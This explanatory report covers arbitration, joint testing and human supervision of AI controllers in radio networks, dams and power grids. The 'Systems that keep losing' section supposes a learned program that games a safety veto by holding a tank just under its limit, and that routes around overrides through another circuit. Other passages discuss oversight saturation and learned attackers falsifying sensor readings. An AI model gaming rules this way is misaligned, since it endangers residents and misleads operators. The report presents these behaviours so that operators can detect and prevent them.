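An arbiter with a good model can avoid such dips by testing the options first. Giannopoulos and colleagues tried this in a simulated network with three radio units and 12 moving users. Two learned xApps set the transmitter power, one to maximise data speed and the other to maximise energy efficiency. The researchers tested five ways of scoring the options: the highest total speed, the lowest power, the best ratio of speed to power, the fewest users below a minimum speed, and the fewest users below a minimum efficiency. In the baseline, the last command to arrive won, so the choice was effectively random.

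Power use fell under all five scoring rules, but data speed improved only under the rule that maximised it. The energy-efficiency xApp's command prevailed in the vast majority of the conflicts. Always giving that xApp priority might therefore have worked nearly as well, without the twin.

The researchers had also used the same software as the twin to train the xApps, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with an inaccurate twin. Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh (2025), in *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler*, object that the method's success depends heavily on the twin and that testing every command may take too long.

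Almohammedi and colleagues designed an arbiter that checks the twin as it runs. It chooses among 21 power settings, from one xApp's request to the other's, to maximise

total speed − *w* × power

where *w* is the weight the operator gives to saving energy. After each step, it compares the twin's prediction of this score with the measured value and updates a running error:

new running error = 0.7 × old running error + 0.3 × latest error

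While the running error is below 1, the arbiter follows the twin. Otherwise it returns to the setting that has given the best measured result so far.

The researchers simulated seven cells and 42 users, and gave the twin errors of up to 10 decibels in the power of neighbouring transmitters. They measured how far each method fell short of the best setting, from 0 (the best setting) to 1 (the worst). Their arbiter averaged 0.017, and a method modelled on COMIX, which always trusted the twin, averaged 0.159. Always granting the energy-saving request (0.046) and always taking the midpoint (0.053) also did better than trusting the inaccurate twin.

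When the twin's error was largest and energy had a low weight, the new arbiter kept the total speed at about 64 megabits per second, compared with about 53 for the method that always relied on the twin.

These results probably overstate how well the new arbiter works, because the researchers picked the threshold of 1 from the same runs they report. The twin was also accurate for the first ten steps, which gave the arbiter time to find a good setting to return to. The best setting didn't change afterwards, whereas on a river, a storm could make last week's best release dangerous.

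The check also takes time to detect a fault. If the twin is suddenly wrong by 2 at every step, the running error is 0.6 after one step and 1.02 after two. An xApp's cycle lasts at most a second, so in a radio network the check would find the fault within about two seconds. A reservoir program that decides once a day would follow the faulty twin for two days.

### A learned scheduler

An arbiter can decide which programs should run, rather than judging each command. Cinemre and colleagues simulated four radio units and 16 users with two learned xApps. One set the power for each block of radio capacity and the other assigned the blocks to users. They conflicted indirectly, for example when the first put power into a block that the second had not assigned to any user. Running both without coordination reduced performance by 5% with light traffic and slow-moving users, and by 16% with heavy traffic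 and fast-moving users.

The researchers trained a scheduler to choose which xApps to run, based on the users' average speed and the amount of traffic. It did better than the uncoordinated pair but worse than either xApp alone. When they also let it choose two simple programs that divided the power or the blocks equally, it beat every other arrangement, including each xApp alone.

The likely reason is that each xApp had learned its task while the other resource was divided equally. In the first version of the scheduler, an xApp that was switched off left its last settings in place, so the other xApp had to work in unfamiliar conditions. A valley operator who uses a scheduler should likewise include a simple, predictable program for each setting.

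A learned scheduler is most useful when a conflict appears only in some conditions, and the severity of this conflict suggests that it does. But a scheduler trained on ordinary winters would have little basis for choosing between the dam and the grid in a record storm.

### Waiting before choosing

Some conflicts end without intervention, so Wadud and colleagues built an arbiter that can wait before intervening. One xApp raises transmitter power to improve coverage, and another lowers it to save energy. The arbiter predicts the weakest signal that users will receive, with a margin of 3.36 decibels either way, which covered 95% of errors in earlier runs.

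If even the pessimistic prediction meets the required signal strength, the arbiter lets both commands through. If even the optimistic one falls short, it reduces or blocks the power cut. If only the optimistic prediction meets the requirement, the arbiter withholds the power cut and waits for new measurements, but it has to act after at most two cycles, or one second.

The researchers tested this method against no arbitration and against a fixed priority for coverage, in 20 simulated runs with 13 base stations and 117 users.

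| Rule | Data speed (megabits per second) | Energy used (joules) | Decisions made with the signal too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arbitration | 68.4 | 4,513 | 92.8% |
| Fixed priority | 76.8 | 4,426 | 78.5% |
| Wait when uncertain | 80.2 | 4,396 | 58.2% |

The new method was better on every measure, but the claim of 30% fewer interventions comes from one selected run and depends on what counts as an intervention. In that run, the fixed priority intervened in all 400 conflicts and the new method in 280. The new method also held back commands in another 101 conflicts. If these count as interventions, the reduction is only 4.75%.

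The signal also remained too weak in more than half of the decisions. In 30 cases, the arbiter couldn't meet the requirement even by blocking every power cut. The operator needs a fallback mode for when none of the available commands is good enough.

All four experiments ran only in simulation, and a wrong choice on a radio network is usually easier to correct than one on a river. A phone call may suffer for a second before the arbiter tries again, but a flood can't be undone. Averaging over thousands of decisions is a reasonable way to judge a phone network, but it suits a dam less well because one bad release can outweigh years of good ones. The 95% margin also assumes that future errors will resemble past ones, which is least likely in extreme weather, when fire and flood decisions matter most.

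Withholding a shutoff in high wind is also riskier than withholding a power cut at a transmitter, because it leaves a dangerous line live rather than wasting a little energy.

### When a shutoff meets a pumping request

The choice of rule changes the outcome, as this invented case shows. At 2 p.m., a fire-risk program sends a command to switch off a circuit until 10 p.m. The circuit powers a pump that fills a hillside tank, and the pump has no backup generator. The tank holds 240 of a possible 600 cubic metres. The pump adds 120 cubic metres an hour and the town uses 30, so the tank gains 90 an hour while the pump runs. The water program requests power until the tank is full.

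If the shutoff has fixed priority, the line goes dead at once. The tank then loses 30 cubic metres an hour for eight hours and is empty when the power returns. If pumping has priority, the tank fills in four hours, but the line stays live in the wind until 6 p.m.

A safety veto with a time limit produces an outcome between these results. Suppose the water program can delay a shutoff for up to an hour while the tank holds less than its firefighting reserve of 360 cubic metres. At 3 p.m. the veto expires and the line loses power, although the tank holds only 330 cubic metres.

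To compare the rules, suppose a fire starts for some other reason at 6 p.m. and the crews use 100 cubic metres an hour on top of the town's 30.

| Rule | Time the line stays live | Water in the tank at 6 p.m. | How long it lasts in the fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutoff first | None | 120 cubic metres | 55 minutes |
| Pumping first | 4 hours | 600 cubic metres | Until the power returns |
| Shutoff first, with a one-hour veto | 1 hour | 240 cubic metres | 1 hour 51 minutes |

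The veto doubles the time that the hydrants work, at the price of one more hour with a live line. Let *r* be the chance that the line starts a fire in that hour and *L* the damage such a fire would do. Let *q* be the chance of a fire from another cause during the shutoff and *S* the damage that the extra water would prevent. Leaving aside the shorter outage, the veto reduces the expected loss only when

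*r* × *L* < *q* × *S*

If *L* is $200 million, *S* is $10 million and *q* is 1%, the right-hand side is $100,000, so *r* has to be below 0.05%. A veto that is sensible while the wind is rising could be reckless an hour later, so it should also end as soon as the wind passes a second, higher threshold.

The time limit also protects against faults. If the tank's gauge were stuck at 240, a veto without a limit would keep the line live all afternoon. The two companies have to agree beforehand what happens when the hour is up. Otherwise, the power company's staff may expect the shutoff to proceed while the water company's staff expect another hour of pumping.

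### Systems that keep losing

A system whose command is overridden may compensate by changing other settings. If the shutoff always prevails, the water program might start a second pump on a neighbouring circuit. That circuit may already be carrying load shifted from the lines that are off, so settling a direct conflict over one circuit would create an indirect conflict on another.

A learned program could also exploit the rule. If its score depended on how long its pump ran, it might learn to keep the tank just below 360 cubic metres so that it could always delay a shutoff. The veto would then leave the town with less water at the start of every windstorm.

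The experiments with COMIX and the scheduler can't show how often this would happen, because the xApps had finished training before the tests and couldn't adapt to the arbiter. An operator can look for it by counting how often the arbiter overrules each system and checking whether that system's other settings change afterwards. In the pump example, the operator would look for more load on the second pump's circuit and a tank level that often sits just under the limit.

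Some compensation is useful, though. If the power company sends its shutoff forecast to the water program in the morning, the program can fill the tank before the wind rises, and the shutoff can go ahead without a veto.

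## Testing the systems together

A test of one system can't show how it will behave when the others are running. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), written for Australia's Gradient Institute, argues that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". These agents are programs that use large language models to carry out tasks with little supervision. They can pass errors to each other, misinterpret messages, or act on wrong assumptions about what information another agent has. Agents built on similar models can also fail on the same input.

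Reid and colleagues consider only agents that one organisation configures and controls, and they expect coordination to be harder when the agents have separate owners, as in the river valley. Not every failure they list applies to a reservoir program, which is not a language model, but their central argument does, as the two dams above the town show.

### How many combinations there are

A group of *n* systems contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Each system can be in or out of a combination, which gives 2ⁿ possibilities. Excluding the empty combination and the *n* single systems leaves 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 combinations of two or more.

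| Systems | Pairs | Combinations of two or more | Combinations that include any one system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 11 | 7 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 | 511 |

Testing the systems only in pairs would miss some failures, as it would with the eleven weakly linked controllers described earlier. Faults add more cases to test. If each of four systems can be working, missing, delayed or wrong, the group has 4⁴ = 256 possible states, and a group of ten has more than a million.

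An operator can start with a hazard analysis on paper, then simulate the systems together, replay past events, run the systems live without authority to act, and finally deploy them on a small scale. Nobody can test the systems together in every kind of weather, so the early stages, which cost less, have to identify cases for the later ones. After any update, the operator repeats the stages that the change affects.

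### Hazard analysis on paper

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from Nancy Leveson's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control. It suits coordination failures because it covers accidents in which no part breaks.

Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a lake above its safe level. They then draw the controllers, the commands each one gives and the readings it receives. They examine four ways each command could be unsafe, then look for causes, such as a stuck gauge.

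The table applies the four kinds of unsafe control action to a reservoir gate with two controllers. A flood program opens the gate to make room for storms, and a supply program closes it to save water for summer.

| Kind of unsafe action | Flood program | Supply program |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary command is missing | Doesn't open the gate before a storm | Doesn't close the gate afterwards, so the summer supply drains away |
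| A command is unsafe in the conditions | Opens the gate when the river is already full | Closes the gate while the lake is rising dangerously |
| A command has the wrong timing or order | Opens the gate after the storm has filled the lake | Sends a command to close that arrives after a newer command to open |
| An action stops too soon or lasts too long | Stops the release before there is enough room | Keeps the gate closed after the forecast has worsened |

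Analysts also have to consider the two columns together. Suppose the flood program starts a six-hour release to make enough room for the storm. After two hours, the lake falls below the supply program's target, so that program closes the gate. Both programs did what their designers intended, but the release stopped too soon. The analysts can then set a limit that prevents the supply program from interrupting a flood release, and add this scenario to the simulator's test cases.

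STPA doesn't estimate how likely an accident is, and its results depend on the analysts' knowledge. It can still uncover missing links, because analysts searching for causes have to ask what could make each gauge give a wrong reading or no reading.

### Joining simulators of different infrastructures

The valley's owners are unlikely to have one simulator that covers rivers, power lines and fires. They could instead use co-simulation, in which separate simulators run side by side and exchange values only at certain moments. Kyllingstad (2025), in *Co-simulation errors due to step size changes*, notes that this approach also protects sensitive information about each part. A power company could therefore take part without giving the water agency a full model of its network.

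HELICS is one framework for connecting simulators. According to *Interoperability of Electric Drive Models using HELICS* (2026), each simulator sends a request to advance its clock, and HELICS grants it only when the data will stay in the right order. *Efficient Co-simulator Integration with Application to Smart Grids* (2026) reports that HELICS can connect up to 100,000 simulators but is complex to configure.

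The simulators may treat time differently. *Towards an Efficient Simulation Approach for Transmission Systems with ICT Infrastructures* (2023) joined a power grid, whose quantities change continuously, to a communication network, where events such as a message arriving happen at separate moments. In the test, 39 sensors each sent 30 messages a second, for a total of 1,170 a second. To limit exchanges between the two simulators, the researchers made the network simulator wait at least 1 millisecond before requesting another.

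Between data exchanges, a simulator has to estimate the other simulators' current values. It often holds their last values constant, which *Energy Conservation and Coupling Error Reduction in Non-Iterative Co-Simulations* (2016) identifies as a source of inaccuracy and instability.

The error can be large enough to affect a flood test. Suppose an upper dam's release falls steadily from 100 cubic metres per second to zero over an hour, for a total of 180,000 cubic metres. The lower dam's simulator receives the flow every 15 minutes and holds it constant in between. It therefore simulates 15 minutes each at 100, 75, 50 and 25 cubic metres per second. That adds up to 225,000 cubic metres, which is 45,000 more than the upper dam released. Exchanging data every five minutes would reduce the surplus to 15,000 cubic metres.

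Switching to shorter steps partway through can make the total less accurate. Suppose the release rises from zero to 100 cubic metres per second in one hour and falls back to zero in the next. With 15-minute steps throughout, the lower dam's simulator undercounts the water by 45,000 cubic metres during the rise and overcounts it by the same amount during the fall, so the total is correct. If the software switches to five-minute steps at the peak, the simulator overcounts by only 15,000 cubic metres during the fall, leaving the total 30,000 cubic metres too low.

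Kyllingstad derives this effect for any flow that two simulators both add up over time. When the step changes from *s*₁ to *s*₂ while the flow is *q*, the change adds an error of about

½ × *q* × (*s*₂ − *s*₁)

The calculation here gives ½ × 100 × (300 − 900) = −30,000. In Kyllingstad's own test on a simulated weight and spring, variable steps gave a larger final error than fixed steps, even though the variable steps were never longer. Variable steps did better when the weight started at a different speed.

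An operator can catch such errors by comparing the amount of water that left one simulator with the amount that reached the other. *Energy Conservation and Power Bonds in Co-Simulations* (2016) recommends a similar check for energy. It also reports that engineers often choose the time step by trial and error, without estimating the uncertainty. The survey *Co-simulation* (2017) describes a rule of thumb that bases the time step on how fast the quickest component changes.

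A time step that is too long can also create a false conflict. If the simulators exchange a water level only once an hour, two controllers that would really take turns correcting it may both act on an old value. The simulation can then show growing swings that the real lake wouldn't have. Repeating the test with half the step can help check whether the controllers or the simulation caused the conflict.

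### What published tests can find

Brach del Prever and colleagues introduced PACIFISTA in 2024 to find conflicts between xApps before a phone company installs them. It runs each xApp alone in an emulated network and records how often each setting and outcome occurs. The researchers collected at least 3,000 samples per xApp for each group of users. PACIFISTA then compares the records of two xApps and scores the severity of their conflict from 0 to 1. It admits xApps in order of priority and rejects an xApp if its conflict score with any already admitted xApp exceeds the phone company's threshold.

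The researchers tried this on five simple programs that set capacity at random around different averages. The conflict between the first and second programs had a severity of 0.21, which the researchers associate with a 16% loss of download speed. For the first and fifth, the severity was 0.59 and the loss was 32%. With a threshold of 0.25, the first program could run only with the second, while a threshold of 0.5 also allowed it to run with the third or fourth. When the researchers ran the first program with each of the others, the capacity swung more widely as the difference between their settings grew.

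These losses come from scripted programs, and three learned xApps with a shared goal mostly had milder conflicts. One published score looks wrong, because the conflict between the fourth and fifth programs has a severity of zero, yet they score differently against the third (0.19 and 0.48). Since PACIFISTA compares xApps in pairs, it could admit a group that is unsafe only when all its members run together.

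*Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to predict how the network will perform, which a severity score doesn't show. The method averages the xApps' separate records and gives more weight to the xApp that acts more often, so one that acts every 2 seconds has five times the weight of one that acts every 10. The largest gap between the predicted and measured distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.29 or less in all but one of the reported comparisons. The exception was 0.45, for capacity allocation when the energy-saving xApp acted more often.

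The same weighting suggests that, without arbitration, the dispatch program's commands would determine the turbine flow at the valley's dam more than 99% of the time, because the program acts 288 times for each reservoir decision. But the method assumes that neither program changes its decisions much in response to the other, and according to the paper, it may be less accurate when feedback between them is strong.

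Fang and colleagues prove that records from separate runs can't reveal everything about a joint run. They divide the next state of a network into four parts:

next state = baseline + effect of A + effect of B + joint effect of A and B

If only one controller was active at a time, the joint effect was always zero, so more records of this kind won't help to estimate it. Suppose two dams each release 100 cubic metres per second, but never on the same day. Their records would look the same whether the channel through the town could carry 150 or 250.

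ZODIAC, the search method that Fang and colleagues built, can therefore help choose joint tests but can't replace them. For implicit conflicts, 93% of its ten highest-ranked situations caused a conflict in the simulator, compared with 38% of the top 50. A team with time for only ten joint runs could start with those ten. Its severity ranking is less reliable, with an average correlation of 0.48 between predicted and actual severity, where 1 would be a perfect match.

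Another approach is to give a controller false readings. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) did this in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, using Grid2Op, an open-source power grid simulator. They altered the readings sent to one learned controller but left the grid itself unchanged. The controller relieves overloaded lines by changing connections at substations. Each of the 35 runs lasted up to 28 simulated days.

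In the first test, random faults set a reading to zero or multiplied it by a random factor. Each fault lasted half an hour on average. With a 20% chance of a new fault every five minutes, the grid survived about 95% as long as it did with correct readings. In the second test, the researchers altered readings by up to 10%, which the usual checks on grid data can't detect. This changed fewer than 2 in 1,000 of the controller's decisions.

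In the third test, a learned attacker chose when to interfere and which readings to change. It changed about 53 decisions per 1,000, and the grid survived less than 30% as long as normal. Frequent random faults changed about half as many decisions (27 per 1,000), but survival stayed above 90%. The timing of faults therefore seems to matter as well as their number. Storms can also cause badly timed faults, because they damage gauges when dam managers most need the readings.

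All of these tests stayed within one infrastructure, and Tjhay and colleagues tested only one controller. The 2023 co-simulation did join a power grid to a communication network, but its purpose was to check another simulation method. It is unclear whether anyone has published a joint test of learned controllers from two infrastructures, so a valley operator may have to build one.

### From past events to real equipment

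Replaying a past storm tests the simulator as well as the controllers. Staff should first run the old controllers and check that the simulated river reaches roughly the level the gauges recorded. They can then rerun the storm with the new controllers.

The replay should use only the recorded weather and demand, and the simulator should calculate the levels and flows. If a new program releases more water at noon than the old one, the recorded level at 1 p.m. no longer applies. There may also be few events to replay, as with Edison's shutoffs.

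The next stage is shadow mode, in which a controller receives live readings and calculates commands that nobody carries out. Staff compare these commands with what the existing system did. The comparison can reveal bad data links and direct conflicts, such as two programs requesting different flows at the same time.

Two controllers in shadow mode never affect each other, so the logs can't show how each would respond to the other's actions. Staff can use the logged commands to set up cases in the joint simulator, where the equipment responds to them. In shadow mode, they should also watch for windup, where a controller's requests keep growing because nobody carries them out.

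A limited deployment gives the controllers real authority over a small part of the system. An operator might wait until after the flood season, then start with one gate and a tight rate limit, keeping staff on duty to take over. Some authorities supervise such trials in regulatory sandboxes. RAND's simulated grid suggests that success at this stage doesn't justify connecting many more controllers.

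Updating any system can invalidate earlier test results. In a group of ten systems, changing one affects 9 pairs and 511 of the 1,013 possible combinations of two or more systems. The operator can use the conflict graph to choose which of these to test first, starting with systems that share a setting, an outcome or a source of data.

Some updates come from outside the group. When ECMWF upgraded its models in May 2026, the forecasts changed for every program that used them, including programs whose own software stayed the same. The owners should therefore agree to notify each other before changing a model, a sensor or a forecast supplier, and to keep the old version available in case a joint test fails.

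### Deciding whether the group passes

The owners need to agree on pass marks before they see the results, or they may be tempted to accept whatever the controllers achieve. Tjhay and colleagues offer ways to measure a controller's performance under faults but leave the thresholds to future work with decision-makers. The marks below are a possible starting point for the valley.

| Condition | Test | Possible pass mark |
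|---|---|---|
| All systems working | Past storms and the worst cases from a search | No safety limit broken, and a total result at least as good as the present arrangement's |
| One system missing | Disconnect each system in turn, without warning | The others enter a safe fallback mode within one decision cycle and stay within limits for 24 hours |
| One system delayed | Hold back its messages for up to twice the longest recorded delay | No controller treats an old reading or command as current |
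| One system wrong | Freeze its output, set it to zero, or shift it by 10% | No safety limit broken, and an alarm while staff still have time to act |
| Sudden disturbance | Move a water level or line load away from its target | Each swing is smaller than the last |
| Many systems in fallback mode | Cut a shared data link | Staff can answer every request for help before its deadline |

With four systems and three kinds of fault, each storm has 12 single-fault cases and 54 cases in which two systems have faults at once. The team could run all 12 single-fault cases for every storm and add pairs of faults likely to share a cause, such as a power cut that shuts down both a gauge and a pump.

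Passing many tests still leaves room for rare failures. If the chance of failure is 1% per run, the chance of 300 independent runs without a failure is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

After 300 runs without a failure, the operator still can't confidently rule out a failure rate of just under 1%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 clean runs. Both figures apply only to storms like those in the tests. Even if the systems handle random faults in every run, a badly timed fault could still make them fail. The results may also no longer hold if the controllers keep learning after the tests.

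A simulator also can't include a link that nobody knows about. If its model of the river gauge leaves out the power supply, the simulated gauge will keep working through every shutoff. A practice shutoff could reveal the mistake. On a calm day when the river is low, the power company could warn its customers, switch off the circuit for an hour and ask the water agency which readings had stopped.

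## Human supervision in the control room

Once the systems are in use, control-room staff have to notice conditions that the tests left out and take over if necessary. Someone who supervises several systems needs information that someone who supervises only one does not. Suppose a power station falls 50 megawatts short of its schedule, and a battery holding 100 megawatt-hours makes up the difference, so the grid's frequency stays normal. The station's supervisor sees a small shortfall, and the battery's supervisor sees the battery discharging as designed. Only someone watching both can tell that the grid will run short of power in two hours.

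### What the supervisor has to see

Some commands, such as the reservoir program's daily release, stay in force for hours, and the evening shift needs to know about them before approving anything else on the same river. For every setting, the display should show the command in force, the system that sent it and the time it expires.

Staff also need to see the combined effect of these commands. Separate displays for the two dams above the town can show each release as safe, even though the releases total 200 cubic metres per second and the channel's limit is 150. A shared display would show the total against that limit before either gate opens.

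Compensation is harder to see, because a system that makes up for another's fault keeps the outcome normal. To detect it, staff have to watch how hard each system is working and how long it could continue. For the battery, the useful figure is the two hours of charge left, which a frequency display does not show.

Many control rooms are poorly arranged for this. Bessa (2026), in *AINETUS*, describes them as fragmented workplaces with applications spread over many screens. Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) at RTE, France's high-voltage grid company, wrote in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* that supervision "cannot reasonably scale up anymore" as staff deal with more information and applications.

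Bessa coordinates AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control, which runs until March 2027. According to *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, published by CORDIS, the EU's research information service, the project has built a "hypervision" tool that shows AI recommendations, performance measures and the state of the network in one interface. The researchers are also developing software to predict when an AI agent will fail. They have demonstrated the tool in each of the three sectors, but supervising several sectors at once is a different task.

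### How much attention the systems need

Suppose an operator runs four systems that each make 30 proposals an hour, and staff take 1.5 minutes to review each proposal. The work comes to

4 × 30 × 1.5 = 180 minutes of attention an hour

Reviewing 120 proposals in an hour would take three people working without a pause, or four if each also needs 15 minutes an hour for phone calls, alarms and rest. One person working without a break could review 40, leaving 80 waiting at the end of the hour. The last of those would wait another two hours, and by then the conditions it was based on might have changed.

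The four people could take one system each, but then nobody would compare proposals from different systems. If it takes another 15 seconds to check a proposal against each of the other systems, the load for *n* systems is

30*n* × (1.5 + 0.25 × (*n* − 1)) minutes an hour

The work takes 270 minutes for four systems and 780 for eight. The time nearly triples because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of systems.

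*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which AI agents produce more than people can review. According to the paper, this can go unnoticed for a long time before a visible failure. Reviewers keep approving proposals, so the records look normal.

### Three ways to approve actions

Approval by exception reduces the load because staff review only the commands that a program flags as unusual or risky. The systems carry out the rest on their own. If the program flags 5% of the 120 commands and these harder cases take 5 minutes each, staff spend 30 minutes of each hour reviewing them. Any dangerous command that the program misses goes straight to the equipment.

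Flagging more commands can make this worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource. A reviewer who gets five requests a day can read each one carefully, but one who gets five hundred tires and starts approving them out of habit. The paper's results come from modelling, not from tests of human reviewers.

A program that catches more dangerous commands can still result in fewer being stopped if staff have to rush their reviews. In a hypothetical case, a program flags 6 commands an hour and catches 80% of the dangerous ones, and staff with time to think reject 90% of those. Together they stop 72% of the dangerous commands. A more sensitive program flags 60 an hour and catches 98% of the dangerous ones, but hurried staff reject only 60% of those, so together they stop about 59%.

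Staff can also approve limits in advance and let the systems act freely within them. Spending 40 minutes on the limits twice in an eight-hour shift averages 10 minutes an hour. Staff have to set the limits for all the systems together. If each of the two dams can release up to 100 cubic metres per second, together they could still flood the town, but a limit of 75 each would prevent this. The limits should also expire, because a range that is safe at noon may be unsafe once the forecast changes.

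| Method | Staff time per hour | Main weakness | Suitable actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 180 minutes, or 270 with checks between systems | Queues and approval out of habit | Rare actions, or ones that staff cannot undo |
| Approve by exception | 30 minutes | Dangerous commands that the program does not flag | Frequent actions with clear warning signs |
| Approve limits in advance | 10 minutes | Harm within the limits, or after conditions change | Frequent actions that staff can undo |

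An operator can use all three. Edison's incident commanders approve each power shutoff, which is practical for a measure the company used 14 times in 2025. Approving each bid would overwhelm staff supervising a battery that bids every five minutes.

### Whether people catch the errors

Every form of approval depends on people noticing bad proposals. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated recommendations, can make them less likely to do so. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, found that research on this bias in modern workplaces that use AI was still limited.

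Evidence of automation bias depends heavily on who takes part in the study. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their real work, as they did in all four studies that found no bias.

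That is encouraging for control rooms, whose staff know the equipment and have to deal with the consequences. But the survey suggests that a lack of incentive to review recommendations properly caused much of the bias. Experts who handle 120 approvals an hour may not have time to review each one properly, even if they have the incentive.

Difficult cases seem to affect experts and lay people differently. In experiments for a thesis, Zhang found that lay users relied on AI too much mainly when decisions were hard and after repeated use. But according to *Between compliance and complexity*, ambulance dispatchers used automatic assignments less as emergencies became more complex, and chose ambulances themselves.

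The dispatchers' caution makes sense only if they can still do the job well by hand, but they let the software handle the routine cases that would give them practice. Bainbridge described a similar "irony of automation" in 1983. As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) summarises it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose the skill and awareness they need to intervene. Staff then have to take over in the hardest conditions with the least practice.

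*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites research that links cockpit automation to a loss of fine motor skill among airline pilots, and AI in colonoscopy to a risk that doctors lose skill. This research doesn't show how quickly a dam manager would forget how to set a release by hand. Zinsli, Hamouche and Wäfler compare expertise to a muscle that weakens without exercise, which is a reason to schedule manual work even when the software is reliable.

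Staff may also be confident and busy while missing errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their success at finding defects varied substantially between tasks, but their confidence did not. A control-room manager would therefore learn little about whether staff are catching errors by asking if they feel in control or counting the displays they open.

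There is less evidence from control rooms. AI4REALNET has defined 62 performance indicators, 12 test scenarios, and ways to measure workload and trust, but the CORDIS report covering the year to September 2025 gives no results from tests with control-room staff. Another project, CODA, tested software that predicts air traffic controllers' mental state and adjusts the automation accordingly. CODA reported lower workload, stress and fatigue, but it was evaluating its own early design, partly in a small simulation, and less tired controllers do not necessarily catch more errors.

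GridOptions, an AI-based decision-support tool, takes a different approach to automation bias. Control room staff at TenneT, which runs high-voltage grids in the Netherlands and Germany, use it to relieve overloaded lines. It gives evidence for and against several plans, so staff have to compare them instead of accepting or rejecting one recommendation. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, call it the first such tool in the control room of a high-voltage grid company and say it leaves people in full control.

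In *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support*, Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster point out that decision support tools still offer only one-way assistance. They want tools that let staff and software refine a plan together. This probably takes longer than a yes-or-no approval, so it suits a few important decisions better than 120 small ones.

### Language-model agents in grid control rooms

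Staff can also ask a language-model agent questions in ordinary language. The agent plans the steps, runs other programs (its tools) and explains the results. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* presents one such system as a co-pilot for grid staff. One of its agents combines weather and power management by using weather forecasts to simulate hurricanes and find equipment that could fail.

*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes a prototype in which a planning agent assigns each request to specialist agents. One finds the cheapest output for each power station, and another simulates losing each line in turn to see which losses would overload the remaining lines. Conventional software does the calculations, and any numbers the language models report must come from its stored results.

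The researchers tested GridMind with six language models from 2025. On a standard test grid with 118 connection points, all six succeeded at the scheduling task every time. Much of that success is due to the conventional software, which the models mainly had to run correctly.

A sample answer from the paper shows why someone still has to read the results. It lists 4,242 megawatts of demand but only 3,868 of generation, a gap of 9%. The agent pointed out the gap and suggested it might be a reporting error. But the automatic check still scored the solution 7.2 out of 10, and the answer listed no broken limits, so a hurried reader could have missed the gap.

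The second task, ranking the five most dangerous line failures, had no reference answer. Five models chose the same five lines and reported a worst overload of 137%. The sixth replaced one of those lines with another and reported 165%. If the new line caused the higher figure, the other five models had all missed the worst failure. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that a ranking is right.

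*Grid-Mind* (2026), a separate system with a similar name, analyzes how connecting new equipment affects a grid. It failed 7 of the 56 cases in its developers' test of self-correction.

The California ISO, which coordinates grid reliability across much of the western United States, also uses agents daily. In *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro, an executive at the software company OATI, describes how the agents help with outage management, the review of requests to take equipment out of service. More than 700 new requests arrive each day, and about 3,000 outages are active at any time. Analysts together spend about 40 hours a day on the reviews, or roughly 3.4 minutes per request.

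OATI's agents analyse more than 500 of the next day's requests in under eight minutes each night. They flag anomalies and compare requests with past outages, and the analysts make the final decisions. Khuhro's company built the system with the ISO. The account includes speeds but no error rate, so it is hard to say how much review the analysts can safely give up. If they spent a minute on each of 700 summaries, the work would fall from 40 hours to about 12, but they would depend on the agents to flag the right problems.

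The German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST has limited its agent, GridCompanion, more strictly. The institute's *KI-Assistenz für die Netzleitwarte* (2026) explains that GridCompanion can read data from a grid company's systems but can't intervene in the grid. It runs on the company's own computers and uses fixed analysis programs for the calculations. Fraunhofer's *A Secure Energy Future* reports that a pilot with three German grid operators began in February 2026.

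| System | Reported result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| GridMind, scheduling | 100% success on one test grid | Its developers |
| GridMind, ranking line failures | Five of six models agreed, with no reference answer | Its developers |
| Grid-Mind | 49 of 56 self-correction cases passed | Its developers |
| OATI's outage agents | More than 500 requests in under eight minutes, with no error rate | The vendor and its customer |
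| GridCompanion | No accuracy figure in its announcement | Its developers |

### Permission to read and permission to act

An operator cannot tell from the word "agent" what a system can do to the equipment. *Vom Assistenten zum autonomen Agenten*, an article from the German business publisher Haufe, classifies systems by their access rights. GridCompanion can only read, so in practice it is an assistant. By contrast, an agent in a grid planning pilot works far from the control room but has permission to change the planning data, copying in details from documents.

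Haufe suggests deciding how much freedom an AI system should have at each step by asking what the step can change and how often, whether staff can undo it before it does harm, and whether they can check the situation before and after. The system could usually be free to copy a document's date into a database, but not to open a spillway, because staff cannot recover the released water.

A read-only agent can still cause harm if staff approve everything it recommends, because they are then effectively letting it run the equipment. Writing to a database can also have physical effects. For example, if an agent enters 500 megawatts as the capacity of a line that can carry only 400, the dispatch program may overload the line.

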